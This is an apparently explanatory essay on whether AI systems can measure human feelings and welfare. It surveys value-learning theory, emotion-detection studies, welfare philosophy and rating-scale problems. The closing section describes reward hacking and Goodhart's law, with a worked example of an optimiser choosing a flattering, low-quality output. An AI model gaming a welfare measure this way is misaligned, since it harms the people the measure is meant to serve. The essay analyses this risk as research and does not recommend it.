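A woman who loves rolls and always chooses what she likes most behaves exactly like a woman who hates rolls and always chooses what she likes least. More observation wouldn't tell them apart, because the proof assumes the observer already knows what each would do in every situation.

Scientists often resolve this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation, which doesn't work here. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd explanations, such as that the woman wants nothing and just happens to act as she does, are simpler than the sensible one. A realistic explanation has to describe all her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.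 A full account of a buyer would have to include that difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that realistic explanations are complicated, and any measure of simplicity depends on the language used to write the explanations. But the minus signs alone can cause trouble for a welfare metric, because a score with the wrong sign would count suffering as happiness.

People nevertheless understand one another, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what others probably want and which mistakes they probably make. The paper calls these assumptions normative because observation can't establish them. A theory of valence might supply such an assumption. For example, if valence is the reduction of bodily need, and the woman was 40 units short of energy when she ate, then the roll felt good and we can reject the explanation in which she hates it.

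This method works only if the theory is right, and her behaviour can't confirm the theory because it fits both explanations. The evidence would have to come from what people say about their feelings, on the assumption that they are usually sincere. That assumption is modest, but because the theory's evidence depends on self-reports, the theory can reduce the need for them but not remove it.

### Worley's proposal and its critics

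Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* had earlier proposed defining human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. Worley looks for something more basic, and treats a person's values as the inputs that determine the decisions made by some process in their brain. Preferences, on this account, are only patterns that an observer finds in the resulting actions. Worley's best guess is that the inputs are valence, and that valence comes from minimising prediction error.

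Rohin Shah replied that friends can be aligned without understanding human values. Worley answered that a superintelligent system would optimise much harder than a friend, so small gaps between its measure and its target would matter. Shah asked whether it would be bad for the world if a friend became ten times more intelligent. Worley thought it would, because more effective people do more harm when they are slightly wrong about what is good. Shah didn't share that intuition and said Worley had asserted the danger more than argued for it.

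Shah also doubted that the source of something is easier to model than the thing itself. Evolution produced human beings, but it is much easier to predict people by studying people than by studying evolution. Worley agreed that modelling the source is harder but defended it as a bet that easier methods will fail. Shah's objection seems strong for a welfare metric, because the tests of prediction-error minimisation in people have been discouraging, while asking people how they feel works fairly well.

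Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, accepted that the brain plausibly uses valence as a single scale for rating most decisions, but denied that this makes valence the same as human values. Someone who turns down heroin while knowing how good it would feel is acting on a value that a forecast of their valence would miss. An accurate estimate of valence could still measure how people feel, but it would not fully describe what they care about.

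### Valence as a slope

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, look for the missing assumption in evolution. Taxis is movement guided by a stimulus, as when a bacterium swims towards food. They propose that valence first evolved to link an animal's bodily condition to this kind of movement, and that later animals came to navigate an internal landscape of bodily states in the same way. Valence is the slope of the landscape in the direction of travel:

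valence = d/dt log γ(z) = (steepness of log γ at z) × speed × cos θ

Here z is the animal's position, γ is the density of attractive things there, weighted by what the body needs, and θ is the angle between the animal's path and the steepest way up. Suppose the steepness is 0.2 per millimetre and the animal moves at one millimetre per second. Its valence is +0.2 if it heads straight uphill, +0.1 if it veers 60 degrees from that path, zero if it moves across the slope, and −0.2 if it goes straight downhill. Because of the logarithm, only relative changes in density matter, so a rise from 10 to 11 produces the same total signal as a rise from 100 to 110.

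Sennesh and Ramstead apply the idea to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm whose nervous system researchers have mapped completely. Some of its sensory neurons appear to respond to relative changes in this way, while others sense its internal state and adjust the strength of each attraction. The worm can link cues from different senses, but it doesn't learn that one event predicts a later one. Its movements therefore depend on what it senses now, and an observer can try to reconstruct its landscape without guessing what it believes about the future.

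This avoids the umbrella problem only because the worm, unlike a person, has no forecasts. In Sennesh and Ramstead's example, someone may experience a raised heart rate as romantic attraction or as the effect of exercise, depending on what they believe. Sennesh and Ramstead hope that modelling both bodily state and beliefs would overcome the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. They acknowledge that a human version would need many more dimensions, along with learned associations, concepts and an understanding of other minds. There is also little direct evidence so far that vertebrate neurons detect relative changes.

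Their formula also scores changes, so gains and losses cancel over time, as they do with drive reduction. A worm resting at the best spot in the dish has a valence of zero because its situation isn't changing.

### Looking for the reward function in the brain

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, proposes inferring the brain's reward functions from neural data as well as behaviour, mainly to give AI systems some human motives, such as concern for others, while leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power. The same methods could help estimate valence, but the roadmap lists several ways real reward functions differ from textbook ones. Rewards arise inside the body, have many components and shrink as needs are met. They also change over a lifetime, so a function fitted to a person at twenty may be wrong at sixty.

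One method is to trace the circuits that produce rewards. For example, young songbirds memorise a tutor's song and then practise it. Their dopamine neurons fire in bursts when their own singing sounds better than expected and pause when it sounds worse. The signal originates in areas that have learned the tutor's song, so a goal that meets no bodily need can feed into the reward system. Researchers are far from tracing reward circuits this well in people. Marblestone and Payne point out in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of even one mammalian species.

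Another method is to work backwards from reward prediction errors. Rearranging the formula for the temporal-difference error gives

r = δ + V(present state) − γ·V(next state)

Suppose a woman at a counter expects a roll to be worth 10, and her dopamine neurons signal a prediction error of +2 when she gets it. If no further reward follows, the roll was worth 12 to her. An observer can calculate this only by knowing what she expected, which the errors alone don't reveal. If she had expected 110 and the roll was worth 112, the error would be the same, and so would the smaller errors on later days as her expectation caught up. Recordings of these errors could therefore show that the roll was better than she expected, but not whether it was good.

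The remaining method combines inverse reinforcement learning with brain data, which might rule out some of the planners and reward functions that are consistent with a person's behaviour. Existing techniques handle only small problems, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes the combination as underexplored.

Brain data can be ambiguous in much the same way as behaviour. Researchers sometimes train artificial networks on different tasks and compare them with brain activity, hoping to learn which task the brain is solving. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke no German, so the match could not mean that their brains were translating from German.

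### Modelling a whole life

In *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) want affective computing, the field that builds systems to recognise and respond to emotions, to serve long-term well-being instead of the feelings of the moment. The two can conflict, as when a gambler enjoys years of excitement while losing money, friends and a career.

Their plan begins with a large collection of emotional events. People would answer prompts during the day and reconstruct the day afterwards, recording the situation, what they believed and wanted, what they did, what happened and how they felt. Virtual reality would add situations that are rare or dangerous in ordinary life, such as emergency rescues. From these records, a system would build a causal model of each person, in its simplest form

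X = AᵀX + Z

where X contains the variables, A contains the strength of each one's influence on the others, and Z covers everything the model leaves out. For example, poor sleep might make someone irritable, which leads to an argument and then to a bad mood. A correct causal model could estimate how the person would have felt after a better night. Correlations can't do this, since frowning goes with anger but making an angry man smile doesn't calm him down. AI agents would then practise on many simulated people and learn to adapt quickly to a new one.

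Yin and colleagues propose this system as a research direction and have not built it. Finding the right causal arrows would be hard, because an unrecorded illness could cause both the poor sleep and the bad mood. Someone also has to decide how much each concern counts. Yin and colleagues suggest giving more weight to goals that bring lasting satisfaction, with exceptions for urgent distress, but this is a judgement about what makes a life good, which their data couldn't settle. They also define alignment with well-being as changing the world to better reflect people's preferences, so their approach still relies on preferences.

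### How well current systems estimate feelings

The best recent evidence on text comes from a 2026 competition in which systems read American service workers' short written answers to the question "How are you feeling?" and estimated how the workers had rated their own valence, from 0 to 4. This is a better test than most because research on emotion in text usually relies on labels from outside readers, who can judge only what a writer expresses. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used GPT-5 to produce estimates that correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.667 and were off by about 0.6 points on average. A stronger language model might do better, but no model can recover a feeling that the writer left out, and most of what people write isn't an answer to a question about their feelings.

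The team's best system for predicting how the rating would change from one piece to the next ignored the text and used only the person's earlier ratings, reaching a correlation of 0.675. A simple formula based on the previous rating alone reached 0.615, and adding text to it lowered the correlation to 0.430. Part of the success of earlier ratings is probably an artefact, because someone who has just chosen the top of the scale can only stay there or go down. Even so, a person's last rating seems more useful than their last message for predicting how they will feel next.

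Phones and wristbands collect data all day without asking any questions, but these data are less informative about feelings. The largest recent test, *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), collected 53,139 self-reports from 282 students at a Korean university, along with phone and Fitbit data. The researchers trained systems to predict whether a rating of valence, arousal or stress was above or below the median, without access to the person's earlier ratings. They tested the systems on later days from the same people, on new people, and on students from a different year. They describe the predictive signal as modest. Methods designed to adapt to new people improved on the basic neural network but did not consistently beat the best ordinary models.

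In smaller studies, accuracy depends heavily on who wears the device. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) reports tests of a stress detector on each of 21 people after it had trained only on the other 20. Its balanced accuracy averaged 70%, where guessing would give 50%, but ranged from 51% to 98% across individuals. The only way to find out whom it worked for was to compare its output with their own reports. *DeepFeature* (2025) reports a similar gap between datasets. For people it hadn't trained on, its system scored 80 in one dataset and 55 in another, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

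A personal model can also fail on the person whose data it was trained on. In *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (2026), researchers trained a separate model for each participant. Accuracy dropped below 40% when they tested the models on a whole day left out of training, instead of on random moments from days that were partly in the training data. The models had probably learned to recognise particular days more than moods, and a system in real use would always have to estimate mood on a new day.

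Adding sensors doesn't necessarily make predictions more accurate. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) predicted which social media sessions people would regret. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, adding smartwatch data to phone data improved the score by 0.008, less than the variation between repeated runs. For one participant, the smartwatch data lowered the score from 0.760 to 0.695. The most useful information was how long people had used their phones that day and the day before, so the system was mostly detecting habits. Stress and regret also differ from valence, since a person can be stressed by something exciting or regret an hour they enjoyed.

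Another weakness of faces and voices is that people can control them. Yin and colleagues note that social norms lead people to mask what they feel. Some researchers therefore look for micro-expressions, brief facial movements that are hard to suppress, but most collections of these contain only a few hundred samples, mainly from laboratories. Electrical recordings from the scalp are harder to fake, but researchers don't yet know how to transfer a model to different equipment and stimuli. The brain signature of pain described earlier was much more accurate, but it requires a scanner.

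Using a system in a culture other than the one it learned from is risky, because people in different places follow different rules about when to smile or complain and may use rating scales differently. The studies of Korean students and American service workers don't measure how much accuracy would be lost, since each trained and tested its systems on the same kind of people. Systems already perform poorly on new individuals from the same university, so they are unlikely to do better abroad.

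### What an observer can't see

The main theories of valence depend on variables, such as a person's expectations, that even perfect measurements of smiles and heartbeats would miss. In a gambling game that displays the odds, an observer can use them to estimate what a player expects. Everyday events such as dinner have no stated odds. An observer could estimate how pleasant a person expects dinner to be from that person's past dinners, but only by knowing how the person learns from experience.

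People's reports don't fully solve this, because a high baseline and high expectations can cancel out. Suppose happiness is a baseline plus 7 times the prediction error, and compare two people who each receive a reward of R. The first has a baseline of 50 and expects 10, and the second has a baseline of 64 and expects 12:

50 + 7(R − 10) = 7R − 20

64 + 7(R − 12) = 7R − 20

The two people give the same rating for every possible reward, so a system fitted to their ratings can't tell them apart. But if each received exactly what they expected, one would report 50 and the other 64. In a laboratory, researchers can tell the two people apart by varying what they expect. Outside the laboratory, a system would have to ask people what they expect or change their expectations.

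Setpoints are just as hard to observe, since no bodily sign as clear as shivering shows how much company someone needs. A woman who sees a friend once a week may be lonely or content. If the system infers her setpoint from how often she goes out, it assumes she already gets the company she needs, so it would never detect loneliness.

In active inference, the hidden quantity is precision. It could be estimated from people's choices in the runway experiments because the options and probabilities were fixed, but daily life is never that controlled. A man who takes the bus on some mornings and walks on others may be unsure what he prefers, or he may be deciding by the weather. A system that didn't record the weather would mistake this sensible routine for a lack of confidence.

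### Privacy and consent

To fill more of these gaps, a system has to know more about a person. The *EmoPhone* students gave informed consent, installed an app that recorded their phone use and wore a Fitbit for about four weeks. In the later two years, the app also recorded keystroke events. Yin and colleagues' plan would add people's beliefs, goals and most emotional experiences, potentially for much of their lives.

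Yin and colleagues propose two safeguards. In federated learning, the data stay on each person's device, and only updates to a shared model leave it. Anonymisation removes the information that links a record to a name. Both are useful for research on groups but less so for a welfare metric, which has to be about a particular person to help them. A causal model that can predict what would upset someone is sensitive even if the diary it was built from never leaves their phone. Anonymous records can also identify people, since few people share the same home, workplace and sleeping hours.

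Consent also takes more than a signature. The friend who sends a cruel message and the husband in an argument are included in the woman's record without having agreed to it. People who share their own writing may not realise what it reveals. In Hur and colleagues' study, the tone of a few short answers helped predict whether a person's depressive symptoms would get worse over the next three weeks. The effect was small, but GPT-3.5 rated the tone almost exactly as human readers did, so an employer or insurer could make the same inference cheaply.

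People who refuse to take part or stop answering also affect the metric's quality. Zhang and colleagues recruited 328 participants over the three years and dropped 31 who had answered too rarely or had too little sensor data. This is normal in research, but people may well stop answering because they feel bad, so a system that learned only from those who kept answering could be least accurate when someone is most unhappy. Making the prompts compulsory would fill the gap in the data, but people who can't refuse to be monitored have a good reason to hide how they feel.

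## From moments of feeling to a person's welfare

Suppose someone solved all these problems, and a wristband could record exactly how good or bad the woman from the bakery feels at every moment. To turn a year of these readings into a measure of her welfare, we would still have to decide whether feelings are all that matters to how well her life is going, how to add up the moments, and how to compare her readings with someone else's.

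### Three theories of welfare

Hedonists, who equate welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain, argue that nothing can be good for someone if it never affects how their life feels. On this view, health, money and friendship are good for people only because they lead to better experiences.

Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Their main argument is that welfare has to suit the person whose welfare it is, and people want many things besides pleasure. If a woman wants a faithful husband and he has an affair she never finds out about, her valence may be the same as if he had been faithful, but she hasn't got what she wanted.

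According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man who can solve difficult mathematical problems but takes pleasure only in counting blades of grass. The man enjoys his life and has what he wants, yet many people feel that he is missing something. But Rawls himself accepted that counting grass would be good for him.

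Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *AI Wellbeing* that, on all the major theories, welfare depends at least partly on a person's mental life. But mental life includes desires and beliefs as well as feelings, so a perfect record of valence could still leave out much of what a theory counts toward welfare.

### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone connected to it would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend, when they were actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Many people say they would refuse to spend their lives in it, even if those lives would be more pleasant. If they are right that connecting would be worse for them, welfare must include something besides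 experience. The wristband would not measure it, because it would give the same score to a real friendship and a perfect imitation of one.

Hedonists reply that people may have other reasons to refuse. A father may think he ought to look after his children, and so stay out of the machine even if his own life would go better inside it. People may also worry that the machine will break. Nozick's example rules out such problems, but it's hard to ignore them when imagining the choice.

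People may also prefer the life they know. To test this, Felipe De Brigard asked students in a 2010 study to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along. When he gave them no details about their real lives, about half wanted to stay connected. Familiarity therefore seems to explain some of the reluctance to enter the machine, but probably not all of it, since the other half were willing to give up a familiar life for a reality they knew nothing about.

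Hedonists can reply more generally that what people want may differ from what is good for them, as it did for the volunteers who chose the longer cold-water trial. They can also explain why people would care about reality even if only pleasure benefited them. People who pursue real projects and friendships often end up happier than those who pursue pleasure directly. This shows that the intuition could be mistaken, but gives no reason to think it is.

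### How much a perfect score would capture

If hedonism is true, a perfect valence score contains everything needed to calculate a person's welfare. On a desire theory, how much of a person's welfare the score captures depends on what that person wants. It would capture most of the welfare of someone who mainly wants to be comfortable, but little of the welfare of someone who would give up comfort to finish a novel.

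*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) cites a study in which maximising happiness explained people's choices in only 80% of cases. This doesn't mean happiness makes up 80% of welfare on a desire theory, because the happier option is often better in other ways too, and the remaining 20% could include some of the most important choices.

On an objective-list theory, the share of a person's welfare that a valence score captures depends on what is on the list and how much each item counts. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes research that treats flourishing as a combination of health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. People with good relationships tend to feel better, so a valence score would often rise along with other items on the list. But if a friend's affection were fake, the score would not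 reflect that loss unless the person found out.

Kahneman and colleagues avoid taking sides between these theories. They apply their method for adding up experience only where someone has already judged that experience is what matters. That assumption is reasonable when comparing two sedatives, but much less reasonable when someone is deciding whether to become a parent or leave a religion.

### Adding up moments

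People's later judgements of an experience, which Kahneman and colleagues call remembered utility, are close to the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end, rather than the sum of their feelings over time. This pattern is known as the peak-end rule.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes a study in which people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than the series 2, 5, 8, although the longer series only adds discomfort, raising the total from 15 to 19. The peak-end rule, which averages the highest and last ratings, matches their judgment, giving 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one.

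The rule also worked for patients who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The average of their worst and final ratings correlated at 0.67 with their later judgement of the whole procedure. The procedure's duration correlated with that judgement at only 0.03, even though some procedures lasted 4 minutes and others more than an hour. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before, and the patients who had it remembered the procedure as less unpleasant.

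The cold-water experiment shows that people can know how long an experience lasted and still ignore its length. Most volunteers could tell which trial was longer. Among the 21 whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose to repeat the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

These were short episodes, but later research suggests that the pattern holds fairly generally. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, found the peak-end effect in everyday life, using 131,575 ratings from 1,889 people, though its size depended on how they worded the question about the past. Mah and Bernstein (2019) found little sign of it for small,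 simple pleasures. Memory also differs from mood in this respect, since the gambling studies found some evidence that early outcomes have a lasting influence on mood.

The extra minute of colonoscopy added discomfort, so it made patients worse off during the procedure. But patients who remember the procedure as less unpleasant may dread the next one less. The researchers also hoped these patients would be more willing to come back, which could save some of their lives. A sum over a patient's whole life would include these later effects and might well favour the extra minute, but a system that scored each episode separately would miss them.

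### Feeling good and judging that life is good

Life satisfaction can change without a matching change in everyday feelings, and income is the best-studied example. *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) describes earlier research in which feelings stopped improving above about $75,000 a year, while people's evaluations of their lives levelled off only at higher incomes. One interpretation was that extra money matters to well-off people only when they think about their lives.

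The 2021 study asked people how they felt during the day and found no such plateau. Happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 made as much difference as going from $50,000 to $100,000. Researchers from both sides then reanalysed the data together and reported in *Income and emotional well-being* that the plateau exists, but only among the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness in this group rises with income up to $100,000 and then stops. Among the happiest people, it rises faster above $100,000 than below it.

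An unhappy man whose salary rises from $100,000 to $200,000 may say that his life has improved, although he feels no better from day to day. A valence score would show no benefit from the raise. A hedonist would consider that correct, but a desire theorist would say he may well be better off, because he has something he wanted.

### Why rescaled ratings can't compare people

To decide which of two people needs help more, a system has to know who feels worse. Many studies of the happiness equation remove this information before fitting the equation. They rescale each person's ratings to have the same average and the same spread:

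rescaled rating = (rating − the person's average) / the person's standard deviation

Suppose Anna and Ben each rate their happiness three times, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Rescaled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 10 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Ben | 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 10 | −1, 0, +1 |

Ben's ratings are always 40 points higher than Anna's, but their rescaled ratings are identical. Any equation fitted to the rescaled ratings will treat Anna and Ben as equally happy. A third person with ratings of 69, 70 and 71 would have the same rescaled ratings of −1, 0 and +1, so rescaling also hides how much each person's feelings vary.

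The researchers rescale the ratings because they want to know which events move happiness up or down, and without rescaling, people whose ratings vary widely would have too much influence on the comparison between models. But rescaling also makes everyone's average zero, so the researchers can drop the baseline from the equation. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, Chew and colleagues fitted one version of the equation before rescaling, and people with more depressive symptoms had lower baselines (a correlation of −0.35). Rescaling therefore removed some information about who was doing badly.

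### How people use happiness scales

Keeping the raw ratings doesn't fully solve the problem, because Anna may be less happy than Ben or may just give lower numbers. To tell these possibilities apart, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues asked 3,358 people questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100 (*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, 2023). If one person rates a circle 60 and another rates the same circle 75, they probably use the scale differently.

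Two numbers described most of these differences. One is how far a person shifts their answers up or down, and the other is how much they stretch or compress them. For example, one woman's answers might equal 10 plus 0.8 times those of the average respondent. She says 66 when the average respondent would say 70, and 26 when they would say 20. If she rates her happiness at 66, an observer can convert that to (66 − 10)/0.8 = 70.

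After the researchers accounted for random errors and differences in how people use rating scales, the estimated variation in well-being between people shrank by more than half. The adjustment barely changed how life satisfaction related to characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several results for anxiety. In a check of the method, it also brought people's ratings of how tall they were closer to their actual heights.

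The method works better for groups than for individuals. With only a few calibration questions, the corrected score for any one person is biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and correlations instead. A system meant to help one person would need that person to answer many more of these questions. Kaiser, who reviewed the study in The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

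Grey circles also can't show whether a toothache hurts one person more than another. They show how people turn what they perceive into numbers, assuming everyone perceives roughly the same thing, but that assumption is in doubt for pain. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) uses questions closer to welfare, asking people to read descriptions of lives and rate how satisfied each character would be. But readers may fill in missing details differently, perhaps based on their own lives.

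Adding scores also requires equal steps between them. For *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then place the numbers along a line to show how far apart they were. The researchers summarised the spacing with an index that is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. The average among the 883 people who passed the checks was 0.174, so most people's steps were fairly even.

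Small departures from equal steps can still change a decision. Suppose a charity can raise one person's satisfaction from 3 to 5 or another's from 8 to 9. If all the steps are equal, the first option does twice as much good. If the step from 8 to 9 is twice as large as each of the others, the two options do equal good. That scale has an index of only 0.09, about half the average that Kaiser and Lepinteur found.

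They also reanalysed 73 published papers on well-being. About 25% of the results could change direction under a plausible spacing of the scale points, and about 60% could if any spacing were allowed. The relative sizes of effects were more fragile than their directions. For example, unemployment and low income both remained bad for well-being in most analyses, but the amount of income needed to make up for unemployment varied a great deal.

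Another problem is that some people use only a few prominent numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10 (Barrington-Leigh, 2024). Education and income help predict who does this, and Barrington-Leigh finds that the habit has led researchers to underestimate how much income matters for well-being.

Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* argues that researchers should treat scores as comparable between people, and the steps between scores as equal, unless evidence shows otherwise. The slider results give some support to the assumption of equal steps, but the calibration questions show that people use the same numbers quite differently, which counts against comparability.

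### Putting a value on experiences without a price

Gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out unpaid activities such as cooking for one's family or playing the piano. Chew and colleagues proposed using the happiness equation to estimate what such experiences are worth to people. They call it a "computational hedonometer", after an imaginary instrument for measuring pleasure that the economist Francis Edgeworth described in 1881.

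In the experiment, 33 people repeatedly chose between two boxes, one with about 50 points and the other with about 25. They then steered a cursor past four barriers to reach the one they had chosen. Only the points affected their pay, and all of them understood that hitting a barrier didn't reduce it. The software set the cursor's speed so that each person avoided all four barriers on about 70% of attempts.

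People were happier after a clean run than after a collision (63.5 against 60.0 out of 100), and happier after choosing the better box than the worse one (63.8 against 59.5). In the equation fitted to rescaled ratings, performance had a weight of 0.18 and points had a weight of 0.39, so steering well affected happiness about half as strongly as money, although it earned people nothing. Adding performance to the equation raised the share of variation explained from 19% to 26%.

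The researchers also scanned the participants' brains. In people whose happiness depended more on performance than on points, an area at the front of the brain that responds to many kinds of reward also reacted more to performance (a correlation of 0.50). This suggests the weights reflect more than how people fill in rating scales.

To value yoga classes in the same way, researchers would ask people at various times how happy they were and record when they had been to a class. Nobody would have to say how they felt about yoga, so people would be less likely to give the answer they thought was expected. Chew and colleagues haven't yet tried this outside the laboratory. The method suits brief, frequent activities better than raising a child, because the effects of parenthood on mood can last for years and are hard to separate from those of everything else in a parent's life.

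The weights were not very stable either. People's weights from the first and second halves of the session correlated at only 0.35, so the method is probably better at estimating what an activity is worth to a group than to one person. Rescaling does little harm here because the aim is to compare activities, not people. The results could show that swimming lifts Anna's mood more than a small cash payment does, but not whether Anna or Ben is better off.

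### When other people's rewards affect happiness

Adding up welfare across people is harder if one person's happiness depends on what others get. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) studied this in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*. Their 47 participants met in groups of four, then played a gambling game in separate rooms. In some trials, a player and a partner faced the same gamble but could get different outcomes, and the partner's winnings didn't affect the player's own.

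Players were less happy when the outcomes were unequal, whether they had done worse than their partner or better. The researchers added two terms to the happiness equation to capture this:

w₄ Σ γ^(t−j) max(Rⱼ − Oⱼ, 0) + w₅ Σ γ^(t−j) max(Oⱼ − Rⱼ, 0)

Here R is the player's own reward and O is the partner's. The researchers call w₄ guilt, because it applies when the player has more, and w₅ envy, because it applies when the player has less. Both weights were negative on average. If a man's envy weight is −2 points per pound and his partner wins £3 while he wins nothing, his happiness drops by 6 points, on top of the drop from his own disappointment.

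The new terms raised the share of variation explained from 39% to 44%, so players' own outcomes still mattered much more. People who felt more guilt did not tend to feel more or less envy. But the balance between the two was related to how much people gave in a separate task, where they could secretly share £2 or £3 with another player. Those who were happier when their partner won gave away 30% on average, compared with 10% for those who were happier when their partner lost.

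These results create a problem for a system that adds up everyone's valence. People who shared nothing showed envy but no detectable guilt. Their resentment would lower the total whenever someone near them did well, so the system would have a reason to withhold help from their neighbours. A hedonist can reply that resentment hurts and that all suffering counts. Others may think that one person's spite shouldn't reduce what another receives, but then the system needs a rule about which feelings to ignore, and that rule can't be derived from valence.

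### Contentment in deprivation

People often report similar satisfaction after their lives have become much better or worse. The two main explanations are that their feelings have returned to about the same level as before, which psychologists call adaptation, and that they have changed what they mean by the numbers on the rating scale.

Prati and Senik test the implications of the second explanation by comparing people's past ratings of their lives with the ratings they now give those same periods. Suppose a man rates his life at 6 in both 2018 and 2023, but in 2023 he rates his life in 2018 at 8. On his present scale, his satisfaction has fallen by two points. In Ukraine, average ratings were about the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected figures show that the Russian invasion made people substantially less satisfied. The same method suggests that Americans became much more satisfied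 between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although their ratings hardly changed.

This correction depends on people remembering their past satisfaction fairly well. Prati and Senik allow for some errors of memory, but the man may just be assuming that he was happier in peacetime. They acknowledge that ratings alone can't separate the two explanations. A perfect measure of valence could, because it wouldn't depend on a scale that people can reinterpret. The existing formulas are less useful because a prediction error disappears once someone expects their situation, and changes in bodily need cancel over time. Both can therefore indicate adaptation even in someone who feels as bad as ever.

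Suppose a woman's feelings really have adapted to her circumstances. She grew up in a village where girls couldn't go to school, and her husband doesn't let her work or travel. She has never expected anything else, and a wristband that measures feelings perfectly shows that she is as cheerful as most people. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people living in deprivation can learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what seems impossible, which makes pleasure and desire poor guides to how well their lives are going.

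Hedonism implies that she is doing well if her good mood lasts. A hedonist can still support schools for girls, because education might prevent illness and poverty later and bring her pleasures she has never had. But if her life would feel no better with an education, hedonism implies that she herself lost nothing by missing it.

A simple desire theory gives much the same answer, because she has what she wants. Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed. On this view, she is badly off now if she would want to study and work once she had seen what that was like. This seems closer to the truth, but nobody can observe the desires she would have had. If she had lived such a different life, she might also want things that would be no use to her in the life she has.

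Objective-list theories explain most directly what is wrong. She lacks knowledge and freedom, and her cheerfulness doesn't make up for that. But outsiders could write the list and then overrule her. Laukkonen and colleagues want people to choose for themselves what AI systems should help them pursue, because a system could otherwise impose its designers' idea of a good life. That safeguard works less well for her, since her upbringing has limited what she would think of choosing.

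Outsiders can also be wrong about how bad a life is. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) point out that people underestimate adaptation and give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about. Someone who imagines losing the use of their legs thinks about the wheelchair, while a person who has used one for years spends most of the day thinking about other things. When such a person says that life is good, a valence score could confirm it and correct the outsider's mistake. But the woman in the village would score just as high, and the score alone would give an AI system no reason to treat the two cases differently.

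## What happens when a valence estimate becomes an objective

An AI system that only reports a valence score can mislead the people who read it. A system rewarded for raising the score will also tend to find the easiest way to raise it, which may not improve anyone's welfare. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as optimisation that shifts a system towards outputs that do better on the measure and worse on the real goal.

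This can happen even when the measure is a good guide to quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Each output's score is weighted 60% on true quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature, which we can imagine is flattery.

| Output | How often the system normally produces it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
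| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Score and quality correlate at 0.88 across the system's normal outputs, so someone who checked the score on those outputs would probably trust it. But a system that picks the highest-scoring output always produces C, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.40.

### Four ways a measure can fail

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

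In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus random error, so picking high scores also tends to pick errors that raised them. Suppose a system chooses the woman's evenings by their estimated happiness, and its errors vary as much as her true happiness does. An evening that looks 20 points better than average will be only about 10 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to beat, because the system can allow for its errors by discounting high estimates.

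Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down in extreme ones. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for. The happiness equation comes from games with prizes of a few pounds, and those games don't show whether it would hold for the larger wins and losses a powerful system could arrange.

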